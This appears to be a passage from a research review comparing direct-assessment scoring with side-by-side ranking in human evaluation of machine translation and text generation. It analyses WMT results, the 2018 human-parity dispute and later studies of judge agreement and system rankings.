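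This calculation assumes that RR is about as noisy as DA. If RR had no noise and the methods agreed about the true order, there would be about 15 disagreements, but RR does have noise. Bojar and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.357 between researchers who judged the same pair of outputs, and only 0.529 when the same researcher judged a pair twice. The estimates of 15 and 21 are probably too low, because observed differences between systems tend to be larger than the true ones. WMT has published the raw judgments for both methods, so an analyst could replace this estimate with the more reliable split-half comparison.

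Part of the disagreement may also come from how the organisers combine the scores. For English to Russian, averaging the raw DA scores instead of the standardised ones reverses four pairs of systems and leaves a fifth pair tied, even though the judgments are the same. That is half as many reversals as between DA and RR in that contest.

Together, the seven contests give little reason to think that people rank systems differently under the two methods. Russian to English stands out because the two methods ordered six pairs of systems differently, whereas two rounds of direct assessment would be expected to disagree on between two and three.

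### The reversals that are hard to blame on chance

In 18 of the 22 discordant pairs, the DA scores differ by less than two standard errors. These are the other four:

| Direction | Ahead under DA | Ahead under RR | DA lead in adequacy | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | PROMT | AFRL-MITLL-CONTRAST | 0.115 | 4.9 |
| Russian to English | PROMT | AFRL-MITLL-PHRASE | 0.084 | 3.6 |
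| Russian to English | PROMT | ONLINE-A | 0.051 | 2.2 |
| German to English | ONLINE-F | JHU-SYNTAX | 0.057 | 2.3 |

The AFRL-MITLL systems came from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and JHU-SYNTAX from Johns Hopkins University. WMT's RR results showed PROMT and AFRL-MITLL-CONTRAST as tied, while DA showed a clear difference between them. In the other three cases, RR put the two systems in different clusters, in the opposite order from DA.

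The German-to-English reversal is the weakest of the four. WMT's combined DA order uses fluency to break ties in adequacy, and it places JHU-SYNTAX above ONLINE-F. This implies that the difference in adequacy between them was not significant in WMT's test.

PROMT's lead is more secure. It ranks above ONLINE-A and both AFRL-MITLL systems in the combined order, even though all three had higher fluency scores. Fluency decides the order only when the adequacy difference is not significant, so PROMT's adequacy lead over each of them must have been significant. The evidence that PROMT is better than ONLINE-A is still fairly weak, because this is one of 45 pairs compared. A Bonferroni correction would require a lead of about 3.3 standard errors, which PROMT has only over the two AFRL-MITLL systems.

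The remaining four reversals between different RR clusters are weak evidence of anything:

- PROMT is only 1.4 standard errors ahead of UEDIN-NMT, a neural system from the University of Edinburgh, in Russian to English.
- The other three leads are all smaller than one standard error. One is in Czech to English and two are in English to Russian.

### Why PROMT ranked fifth and ninth

PROMT's entry was rule-based, meaning it translated with dictionaries and grammar rules written by people rather than learning mainly from example translations. Such a system could plausibly preserve a sentence's meaning while producing stiff or ungrammatical English.

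The fluency scores support this. Crowd workers gave them in a separate DA task without a reference translation, where they rated only how far they agreed that a text was fluent English. PROMT came ninth of the ten systems, the same place as under RR:

| System | Raw adequacy score | Raw fluency score | RR rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEDIN-NMT | 71.1 | 74.3 | 5 |
| ONLINE-A | 70.8 | 66.7 | 6 |
| AFRL-MITLL-PHRASE | 70.1 | 68.4 | 7 |
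| AFRL-MITLL-CONTRAST | 69.3 | 66.5 | 8 |
| PROMT | 72.1 | 63.8 | 9 |

PROMT has the best adequacy score of these five systems and the worst fluency score. The criterion is therefore a better explanation than the other differences between the two evaluations. If crowd workers were more generous to PROMT than researchers were, they should have been generous about its fluency too. The workers also saw each output alone, so if PROMT looked bad only beside other outputs, it should have done well for fluency.

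A general dislike of rule-based translation among the researchers is also an unlikely explanation, because PROMT's rule-based system won under both methods for English to Russian. The researchers put it alone in the top cluster, and its DA score was four standard errors ahead of the runner-up's. The two methods can also agree on a surprising winner, since WMT's organisers found that rule-based systems scored much lower on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, than their human evaluations would suggest.

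The scores show how much weight the researchers would have had to give fluency. Suppose they judged by a weighted average of the two standardised scores. In Russian to English, PROMT would fall below:

- UEDIN-NMT if fluency had a weight of more than 0.09
- ONLINE-A if it had more than 0.29
- AFRL-MITLL-PHRASE if it had more than 0.36
- AFRL-MITLL-CONTRAST if it had more than 0.58

With a weight of 0.4, for example, PROMT would come eighth, just above the system ranked equal to it in RR. So the researchers could have ranked PROMT as low as they did without caring more about wording than meaning.

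A weighted average doesn't reproduce the whole RR order, though. UEDIN-NMT had easily the highest fluency score in Russian to English and would come second with equal weights, but the researchers placed it fifth in RR, although still in the top cluster.

When the same calculation is done for all six directions into English, DA and RR disagree about 14 pairs of systems on adequacy alone. Five of those pairs are in different RR clusters, meaning that RR could tell the systems apart. If adequacy and fluency count equally, the methods disagree about 18 pairs, but only one of these is in different clusters, and its two DA scores are almost identical. Some of the drop in disagreements between clusters may come from having more data, because the average includes another 57,120 judgments.

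The fluency scores agree with RR in 11 of the 14 pairs on which adequacy and RR disagree, but four of those 11 involve PROMT's Russian-to-English system. Without that system, they agree in 7 of 10 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least 7 agreements 17% of the time. Fluency would also tend to agree with RR if the reversals were only chance errors in the adequacy scores, since better systems usually score higher on both adequacy and fluency. The evidence that the criterion explains the reversals therefore comes mainly from PROMT's system.

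The choice of ranking also affected WMT's conclusions about automatic metrics, which it tests by how closely they match the human results. In their metrics results, Bojar and colleagues give correlations for 17 metrics in Russian to English, and all 17 matched RR better than DA. One version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.950 with RR and 0.817 with DA. BLEU and similar metrics reward wording close to the reference, so they probably put PROMT low, as the researchers did. The order of the metrics also changed. CharacTer, which compares translations character by character, tied for thirteenth when measured against RR but came second against DA.

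### An earlier replication in Spanish and English

Graham and colleagues had already tried DA on systems that WMT had ranked by RR in its 2012 Spanish and English contests, 12 translating into English and 11 into Spanish. They hired crowd workers to score a new sample of the translations. Many were unreliable, and only 94 of 319 passed the checks for adequacy in Spanish to English. That still left about 1,280 adequacy scores per system into English and 1,480 into Spanish.

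The paper compares the pairs of systems that differ significantly under each method, with fluency as a tie-breaker for DA, and reports similar orders in both translation directions. It doesn't give a correlation or a tau between the two rankings. Under DA, the same system was the clear winner in both directions, while under RR no system was significantly better than all its rivals.

In four cases, DA didn't support a significant difference that RR had found. The paper labels the systems with letters, and except for A, B and C, each letter stands for a different system in each of the two directions.

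| Direction | RR result | DA adequacy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | D better than B | D 0.12, B 0.12 |
| English to Spanish | E better than F | E 0.05, F 0.03 |
| English to Spanish | J better than K | J −0.03, K −0.07 |
| English to Spanish | L better than K | L −0.11, K −0.07 |

In two of these cases, DA favors the same system as RR, but the difference is not significant. DA places System K ahead of L, the reverse of RR, but only by about one standard error. So RR and DA's adequacy scores do not clearly contradict each other in any of the four cases.

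The explanation that fits PROMT fits systems B and D less well. The two were level on adequacy, and B was significantly more fluent (a standardised score of 0.24, against 0.14 for D). Judges who cared about both meaning and wording should have preferred B, but RR ranked D higher.

That RR result may have been a false positive. Graham and colleagues used a one-sided test for each pair, in the direction of the observed ranking. Choosing the direction after seeing the results can raise the chance of finding a false difference between two equal systems from 5% to about 10%. With 66 pairs of systems in Spanish to English, a few false differences would not be surprising.

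### Which method found more differences

The two methods can agree on the order of the systems and still differ in how many judgments they need to establish it. Graham and colleagues compared them on this by cutting their DA data down to the size of WMT's official 2012 data, 475 judgments per system for Spanish to English and 670 for English to Spanish. These are the numbers of pairs that differed significantly:

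| Direction | Significance level | RR | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.05 | 13 of 66 | 46 of 66 |
| Spanish to English | 0.01 | 4 of 66 | 37 of 66 |
| English to Spanish | 0.05 | 9 of 55 | 36 of 55 |
| English to Spanish | 0.01 | 3 of 55 | 29 of 55 |

Direct assessment (DA) found 3.5 to 4 times as many significant differences between systems as relative ranking did, at the 0.05 level. However, the comparison depends on what counts as equal effort. Graham and colleagues counted one pairwise judgment as equal to one DA score. They reasoned that a judge who ranks five outputs probably reads each of them twice, which makes ten readings for ten pairwise judgments.

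The statistical tests also favoured DA. For RR, Graham and colleagues used a sign test on the direct comparisons between two systems, and Spanish to English had fewer than 100 such comparisons for each pair of systems. For DA, they could use all 475 scores for each system in every comparison that involved it. A model such as TrueSkill would have let them use the indirect comparisons from RR too.

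The 2016 data gave a different result. Graham plotted the share of significant differences against the number of judgments for all seven directions and concluded that DA found almost as many as RR, which means RR was slightly ahead.

This comparison was also biased, but in favour of RR. WMT copied RR ranks between systems with identical outputs, which gave RR 75% more pairwise judgments across the whole contest with no extra effort. It did not do the same for DA. Graham called the comparison unfair and proposed repeating it without the copied judgments.

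Even a fair count would show only which method is more sensitive, not which one puts the systems in the right order. In Russian to English, PROMT was significantly better than AFRL-MITLL-PHRASE under DA and significantly worse under RR. More judgments would probably have made both results more certain. Anyone choosing between those two systems has to decide how much clumsy wording matters.

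## Does seeing outputs side by side change the verdict on strong translation systems?

By 2018, researchers disagreed about whether some machine translations were as good as a professional's. Direct assessment and side-by-side comparison seemed to give different answers, but the order of the systems changed only slightly when researchers varied little except how many outputs a judge saw at once. Using different judges, different source texts or more context changed the results much more.

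### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had reached "human parity" on news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers used direct assessment to score how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese sentence. The best system had an average standardised score of 0.237, and the professional translation had 0.220.

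Two teams tested the claim by having people compare translations side by side. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the machine translation and the human one. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked judges to rank those two and a third by Google Translate. Both teams concluded that the human translations were still better. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, criticised both studies and the one that made the original claim. They then ran direct assessment again, and their judges also rated the human translations higher.

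| | Method | Judges | Texts written in Chinese | What judges saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | DA | Bilingual crowd workers | About half | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Läubli and colleagues | Choice between two | Professional translators | All | Single sentences or whole documents | Human ahead in whole documents |
| Toral and colleagues | Ranking of three | Two professional translators, three researchers | 299 of 503 sentences | Sentences in order, with the source sentences before and after | Human ahead |
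| Graham and colleagues | DA | Crowd workers | All | Sentences in order | Human ahead |

The critics of 2018 changed the method, but they also changed nearly everything else.

The source texts made a large difference. Half of the test set was English text that a translator had put into Chinese, and the system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler, so it is probably easier for a machine to translate. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) covers 17 translation directions at WMT and reports that translated source texts raise the scores people give to machine translations and sometimes change the ranking of the systems.

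The effect appears in both methods. The DA scores in the next table are Microsoft's, which Graham and colleagues split by original language. The RR strengths come from Toral and colleagues, who used TrueSkill.

| Original language | DA: human | DA: machine | RR: human | RR: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.185 | 0.042 | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| English | 0.252 | 0.434 | 0.77 | 1.06 |

Both methods put the human ahead on the Chinese texts and the machine ahead on the English ones, though the machine's lead was not significant under RR. When Toral and colleagues analysed Microsoft's scores for the Chinese texts alone, the human's lead was significant. Microsoft's DA data therefore already contained the critics' result, but averaging the two halves produced a tie.

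Context mattered too, and here the evidence is more direct. Läubli and colleagues used only texts written in Chinese and had translators judge both single sentences and whole documents. The translators saw the source and chose the version that expressed its meaning better:

| | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Whole documents | 104 | 74 | 22 |

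Only the result for documents was significant. In one six-sentence article, the machine translated an app's name three different ways, including "WeChat Move" and "Twitter Move Car". A judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that kind of inconsistency.

Professional translators who saw the two versions side by side preferred the human translation only when they could read the whole document. On single sentences they leaned slightly towards the machine, while crowd workers' DA scores for the Chinese texts favoured the human translation. This difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't suggest that showing the versions side by side helps the human translation.

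The result for documents is also less secure than it looks. If the judgments were independent, a split of 104 to 74 would be 2.25 standard errors from an even split. But two translators judged each document, and their judgments were probably correlated, since Läubli and colleagues report kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. Allowing for a correlation of 0.3 reduces the 2.25 to 1.97, which is barely significant.

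The result also depended on what the judges were asked. Other translators, who saw no source text, chose the version that was better English. They preferred the human translation even for single sentences, by 106 to 66. Microsoft's DA judges had scored only meaning, so they had no direct way to reward better English.

Finally, the judges differed in skill. In the study by Toral and colleagues, the two professional translators rated the human well ahead of the Microsoft system, with strengths of 2.25 and 1.20. The three researchers saw the same screens, but their judgments gave strengths of 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant.

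#### The reply

Graham and colleagues accepted the criticisms about source texts and context but objected to the return to relative ranking, which they considered outdated and prone to low agreement between judges. They also pointed out that Microsoft's sample was much smaller than it seemed. Each system had 1,629 judgments after the quality-control items were removed, but these covered only 181 different sentences, 92 written in Chinese and 89 in English. Scoring a sentence nine times makes its score more reliable but doesn't reduce the risk that the chosen sentences are unrepresentative.

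A small sample is a particular problem when the claim is that two translators are equal. Under Microsoft's definition, collecting less data makes parity easier to reach. Graham and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a real but small difference, where the worse system's output gets the higher score 47% of the time. The chance is about 8% with 55 items, and it takes roughly 1,500 items to reach 80%. The critics' own finding of a tie has the same problem, since 189 comparisons of single sentences would usually miss a difference of that size.

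The new round of DA used only texts written in Chinese and showed the sentences in their original order. The human translation scored 80.3 and the Microsoft system 76.5, a significant difference based on around 900 different translations from each. The human translation also scored higher when the crowd workers rated whole documents, but with only about 110 documents for each, the difference was not significant.

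Judges who scored one translation at a time had now reached the same verdict as judges who compared translations. The two teams of critics later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They attributed the finding of parity to the choice of judges, the lack of context and the way the reference translations were made, none of which is a difference between scoring and comparing.

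### Opposite verdicts from the same screens

WMT 2019 produced more claims of this kind. Under DA, a Facebook system was significantly better than the human translation for English to German, and level with it for English to Russian and German to English. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had people compare the translations of the first 20 documents in each test set side by side. Some judges were translators, and the others were native speakers of the target language who knew the source language well. In the table, "level" means that the difference was not significant.

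| Direction | WMT's DA | Translators, side by side | Non-translators, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Machine ahead | Level | Level |
| English to Russian | Level | Human ahead | Human ahead |
| German to English | Level | Human ahead | Machine ahead |

Side-by-side judging appeared to change every verdict, but for German to English the verdict also depended on the judge. Both translators preferred the human translation (46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest ties), while the one non-translator preferred the machine translation by 66% to 19%. All three saw the same translations in the same format, so presentation can't explain their disagreement.

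WMT's DA judges for German to English also compared each output with a reference translation. The machine translation was much closer in wording to that reference than the second human translation was, so the judges may have marked the human translation down for different wording. Toral's judges compared the translations with the German source.

Side-by-side presentation is most likely to have changed the verdict for English to Russian. Translators preferred the human translation by 42% to 34% and non-translators by 46% to 36%, although DA had found no significant difference. But Toral's judges could also see the neighbouring source sentences and open the whole source document, while WMT's judges saw one sentence at a time, in order.

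### How much rankings change when every output appears alone

Two rating methods can disagree far more than they do in any of these comparisons with DA. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-scored ten sets of translations, some of them by humans, from each of two WMT 2020 contests. Professional translators marked errors under MQM. A separate group of professionals gave each segment a score from 0 to 6, and so did a group of crowd workers. All the judges saw one system's translation at a time, as WMT's DA judges had.

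The published scores make it possible to count the pairs of systems that each method put in the opposite order from MQM:

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's DA | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

For Chinese to English, WMT's DA and MQM disagreed on half of the 36 pairs, as two random orders would on average. (There are only 36 because WMT didn't score one of the two human translations.) The professionals' simple scores gave almost the same order as MQM. These professionals did not mark errors, so the detail of MQM can't be the main reason it disagreed with DA. Their skill is a likelier reason, although they also gave three scores per segment, while WMT averaged fewer than one usable score.

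Half of the 34 reversals between DA and MQM involve a human translation. One of these translations was a deliberately free paraphrase of another. WMT's judges placed it last of ten for English to German, while both groups of professionals placed it third, above every machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less skilled judges prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check.

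Chance probably accounts for many of the other reversals. In Chinese to English, the eight machine systems had standardised DA scores between 0.028 and 0.102. With about 1,720 scores per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems is roughly 0.034, so even the best and worst machine systems were about two standard errors apart. The human translation was nearly four standard errors below the best machine system, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

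*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that different rating protocols still rank newer systems inconsistently, and that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy. Because rankings can change from one rating protocol to another, if systems rank differently under direct assessment and a comparison method, that is weak evidence about the effect of seeing outputs side by side unless the judges and their instructions stay the same.

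### The same judges, separately and side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, came much closer to holding everything else constant. They took news translations from WMT's 2023 contest and had professional translators judge them in three ways:

- **Separate MQM:** the judge marks the errors in one translation at a time.
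- **Side-by-side MQM:** the judge sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both.
- **Side-by-side ranking:** the judge marks no errors and says whether one translation is better, much better or about the same.

The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, and they could see the surrounding text. Unlike WMT's old RR, the ranking method counts "much better" double, so its results partly reflect the size of the gap between translations.

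Comparing every pair of systems would have cost too much, so Song and colleagues chose five pairs for Chinese to English and five for English to German. They picked pairs that an automatic metric couldn't separate, which makes this a harder test than one that includes a few very bad systems. After they excluded one judge who marked far more errors than the others, 220 Chinese-to-English segments and 104 English-to-German segments remained.

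The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last row counts how many differences between systems have a p-value below 0.05.

| | Separate MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
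| Tied segments, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Tied segments, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Significant differences, of ten pairs | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three methods gave the same order for the five Chinese-to-English pairs. They also agreed on four of the five English-to-German pairs, including one in which the human reference finished ahead of GPT-4. The exception was a pair of anonymised online services, ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y. Both kinds of MQM put ONLINE-A significantly ahead, while the ranking put ONLINE-Y ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.258). Judges called 37% of their individual comparisons of these two systems ties, so there is little reason to think they preferred ONLINE-Y.

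Ranking improved agreement only modestly, raising alpha by 0.02 for Chinese to English and by less than 0.01 for English to German. Side-by-side MQM improved it more, particularly for English to German. This suggests that seeing both translations helps most when the judge also has to find the errors in them.

Ranking produced the most ties but also the largest number of significant differences between systems. Both can happen because removing false differences between translations can make real differences between systems easier to detect. For example, if two translations contain the same mistake and a judge marks it in only one, separate MQM records a difference that doesn't exist, and a tie would be more accurate.

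Judges seem to miss shared mistakes when they see translations separately. Song and colleagues measured how consistently judges marked the same error when it appeared in two translations. For Chinese to English, consistency rose from 27% with separate MQM to 68% for translations on the same screen, and to 47% for translations that the judges never saw together. For English to German, the figures were 45%, 79% and 64%. Perhaps the judges learned from some comparisons what to look for in the rest.

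If Hsee is right that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone, judges who see translations side by side should notice more errors of meaning. For Chinese to English, annotators did mark more major accuracy errors in side-by-side MQM. For English to German, the mix of errors hardly changed. The ranking of the chosen systems stayed the same for both language pairs.

One weakness is that the separate MQM evaluation dates from 2023 and the side-by-side judgments from 2024, so by the second round the judges had another year of practice and had already seen the translations. Ten pairs are also too few to show how the ranking of an entire contest would change.

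Readers of novels gave similar verdicts whether they compared long excerpts or short passages. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 keen readers compared published human translations with translations by an AI pipeline. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%) of whole excerpts, each about 8,000 words long, and in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%) of short matching passages. Only the second result was statistically significant, but there were far more passages than excerpts. The readers tended to prefer whichever version they thought was human, although they guessed correctly only 17 times out of 30.

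### One to four outputs on a screen

The cESA experiment by Zouhar and colleagues is the clearest test of presentation because it changed only the number of translations on the screen. Judges gave the same kind of score, with the same instructions and scale, whether they saw one translation or three, so a difference between the two conditions can't come from asking a broader question.

The researchers used 97 English segments from WMT's 2025 contest, taken from news, videos and screenshots of social media posts. Professional translators scored ten Japanese versions of each, nine by machines and one by a human. A translator who saw a document with three versions per screen judged all its versions that way and never saw it in another format. The table gives the average scores with one and three versions per screen, and the ranks in all four formats:

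| System | Score, one version | Score, three versions | Rank, one | Rank, two | Rank, three or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Algharb | 80.1 | 82.6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CommandA-MT | 76.5 | 78.1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 4 | 4= | 4 |
| Human | 75.5 | 81.3 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ONLINE-B | 72.4 | 76.0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
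| Mistral Medium | 70.9 | 76.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Yolu | 66.4 | 70.8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 64.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Showing three versions per screen instead of one reverses the order of 4 of the 45 pairs (Kendall's tau = 0.82). The human translation rises from fifth to third, passing CommandA-MT and Claude 4. Those two also swap places, as do ONLINE-B and Mistral Medium. Showing four versions per screen gives the same order as showing three.

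With two versions per screen, the human translation still ranks behind CommandA-MT and ties with Claude 4, so a comparison alone is not enough for judges to appreciate human work. The order with two versions is very close to the order with one, differing by one reversal and that tie. The orders with two and three versions differ by four reversals and a tie, so the two side-by-side formats differ from each other at least as much as the two-version format differs from isolated scoring.

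The human translation's rise could also be due to chance. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points with one version per screen and 17 with three. If two translators scored all 97 segments in each format and their errors were independent, a change in the gap between two systems would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The human translation gained 4.2 points on CommandA-MT and 3.0 on Claude 4, both less than two standard errors. Laniqo, the weakest system, gained more points than the human translation did.

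To measure stability, Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems from random samples of 10% to 90% of the data and computed the tau between each of these rankings and the ranking from the full data. The average was 0.80 with one version per screen and 0.81 with three, about the same as the tau of 0.82 between the two formats. This is consistent with the format making no difference, but the comparison is rough. The small samples are noisier than a full round of judging, which lowers the average, while each sample is part of the data it is compared with, which raises it. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

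The researchers ran every evaluation twice with different translators, so an analyst could get a better baseline from the published data. The tau between two rounds with one version per screen would show how much of the reordering is due to chance.

#### What the neighbours did to the scores

Seeing other translations did change the scores themselves. Every system scored higher when judges saw its output alongside others, by an average of about 4 points with three translations per screen and 7 with two. The average gap between scores for different translations of the same segment also fell, from 22.2 points when judges saw each translation alone to 12.9 when they saw three on one screen.

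The designers of DA expected a translation to lose points beside a very good one. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of the same translation on screens with stronger and weaker neighbours. Stronger neighbours lowered its score by about half a point on average. The estimates varied from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of versions and on how the researchers measured the neighbours' strength. Neighbours with similar wording made almost no difference.

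Half a point could change the order of ONLINE-B and Mistral Medium, which were only 0.1 apart with three versions per screen. But the researchers assigned neighbours at random, so no system consistently appeared beside unusually strong ones. The best system has slightly weaker neighbours on average, because it can't be its own neighbour. That would exaggerate its lead a little, but it wouldn't put a worse system ahead of it.

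The time saved by showing three versions instead of one varied with the material. The average time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news and from 100 to 71 for videos, but stayed at about 55 for social media posts. Showing two versions was enough to get most of the overall saving.

Some of that saving may reflect less thorough checking. The translators marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one version and 1.5 when they saw three, which may also be why the scores rose. If seeing versions side by side mainly exposed errors that translators would otherwise miss, they should have marked more. Different translators agreed more closely when they saw three versions, but a translator who scored the same version twice was no more consistent than when seeing one.

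## Do ratings and comparisons agree outside translation?

Few researchers have checked whether ratings and comparisons rank systems differently outside translation, and there is little evidence that they do. Most studies measure whether judges agree with each other more when they rate or when they compare. That shows how reliable each method is, but not whether the two methods give the same order. If every rater cared only about accuracy and every comparer only about style, the judges could agree perfectly under each method and the two orders could still be opposite. The two methods can also give the same order when judges disagree about half the outputs, if their disagreements cancel out.

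### Are comparisons more reliable?

Comparisons are usually more reliable than ratings, although the advantage is often smaller than it first appears. Belz and Kow studied only reliability. They report how well the judges agreed and how many pairs of systems differed significantly, but not how either method ordered the systems. They tested Wikipedia articles, weather forecasts, and short descriptions, such as "the small blue fan", that had to pick out one of seven pictured objects or faces. Each cell of the table gives the figure for ratings first and the figure for comparisons second. Agreement is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1.

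| Texts | Quality judged | Judgments | Significant differences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Clarity | 300, 300 | 19, 26 (of 45) | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Wikipedia articles | Fluency | 300, 300 | 27, 24 (of 45) | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 484, 1,210 | 24, 34 (of 55) | 0.50, 0.63 |
| Weather forecasts | Readability | 484, 1,210 | 23, 32 (of 55) | 0.53, 0.54 |
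| Picture descriptions | Clarity | 896, 3,136 | 7, 19 (of 28) | 0.47, 0.57 |
| Picture descriptions | Fluency | 896, 3,136 | 15, 22 (of 28) | 0.68, 0.65 |

Comparing produced more significant differences in every row except fluency in the Wikipedia articles. Belz and Kow suggest that this exception may be partly due to that experiment's design, in which judges compared every system only with the human original. Comparing also improved agreement on clarity in all three experiments, but agreement on fluency and readability hardly changed.

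In two of the three experiments, though, there were 2.5 to 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings, and more data alone makes more differences statistically significant. The F ratios that Belz and Kow report allow a rough correction for this. F is large when the differences between systems are large relative to the scatter within each system's scores. If a comparison were as informative as a rating, F − 1 would grow in proportion to the number of judgments.

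For the weather forecasts, F was 23.5 for clarity and 24.4 for readability when judges gave ratings. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of comparisons covered only about 940 of the 1,210 collected, or 1.9 times the number of ratings. The larger number of judgments alone should have raised F to about 45 and 46. It rose to 45 and 41, so a comparison was no more informative than a rating. For the picture descriptions, the extra judgments should have raised F from 6.4 to 20 for clarity and from 17.2 to 58 for fluency, but it reached 47 and 89, so a comparison was more informative than a rating.

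The ratings of the picture descriptions are the closest to DA, because judges gave them on an unmarked slider scored out of 100. Judges used the slider so differently that the F ratio for clarity was twice as large for judges (13.1) as for systems (6.4). Even so, the judges who rated fluency agreed slightly more about the order of the systems than the judges who compared it. Standardising each judge's scores, as WMT does, would remove much of the variation between judges, so DA should be more reliable than these ratings.

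#### The scale or the company?

For the Wikipedia articles and weather forecasts, Belz and Kow's raters chose one of five or seven points, while the comparers moved a slider. The type of scale therefore changed along with the presentation. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, separated the two. They took 100 outputs from each of three programs that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowd workers judge each output by each of three methods:

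- **Six-point rating:** the worker sees one system's output and picks a point on the scale.
- **Magnitude estimation:** the worker sees one system's output and a reference sentence with a fixed number. An output that seems twice as good as the reference gets twice the number.
- **RankME:** the worker does the same for the outputs of all the systems together.

The first two methods differ mainly in the scale they use, and the last two differ mainly in whether the worker sees the systems side by side. The table shows agreement between workers as an intraclass correlation, which is about 0 when they agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

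| | Six-point rating | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For overall quality, the change of scale raised agreement by 0.19, and side-by-side presentation raised it by only another 0.08. For naturalness, each change added 0.15. Direct assessment already has a fine scale, so an organiser who switched from it to comparisons could expect only the gain from side-by-side presentation.

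These figures come from workers who judged one quality at a time. When workers judged all three on the same form, agreement about overall quality fell to 0.02 with six-point ratings and 0.10 with RankME. Asking about one quality at a time therefore improved agreement more than changing the method. On the combined form, agreement about informativeness was clearly higher with six-point ratings (0.93) than with RankME (0.72).

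#### Experts who judged the same items both ways

In both of these studies, the raters and the comparers could be different people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the same experts do both. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in three groups of 50, with five experts per group. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs from their group on the same five qualities. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the rating system from chess, which is related to the Bradley–Terry model.

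Kendall's W was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The researchers also repeatedly split the experts in half and correlated the two halves' rankings, which gave an average correlation of 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. Both results concern reliability. To test whether ratings and comparisons produce different rankings, the researchers would also need to correlate one half's ratings with the other half's comparisons.

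The comparisons had two advantages in this study. The experts made them after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings. The ratings also allowed only five values, so in a group of 50 paintings, each expert had to give both paintings the same score in at least 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs. A scale from 0 to 100 would have allowed finer distinctions.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller study. Eight people judged how well captions matched images, and they worked faster and agreed more when making comparisons than when giving ratings.

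### Do systems change places?

Novikova and colleagues also compared the system rankings. They treated two systems as different only if a bootstrap test found a significant difference. An equals sign marks systems with no significant difference between them.

| | Six-point rating | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Slug2Slug = TGen, then Sheffield | Slug2Slug, TGen, Sheffield | Slug2Slug = TGen, then Sheffield |
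| Overall quality | Slug2Slug = TGen, then Sheffield | Slug2Slug = TGen, then Sheffield | Slug2Slug, TGen, Sheffield |
| Naturalness | Slug2Slug = Sheffield, then TGen | All three level | All three level |

When two methods both found a significant difference between the same two systems on the same quality, they favoured the same system. The methods differed only in which differences were significant. Only RankME separated all three systems on overall quality, and only magnitude estimation did so on informativeness. The six-point ratings found six significant differences in total, and each of the other methods found five. However, two of those six were on naturalness, where the raters barely agreed with one another.

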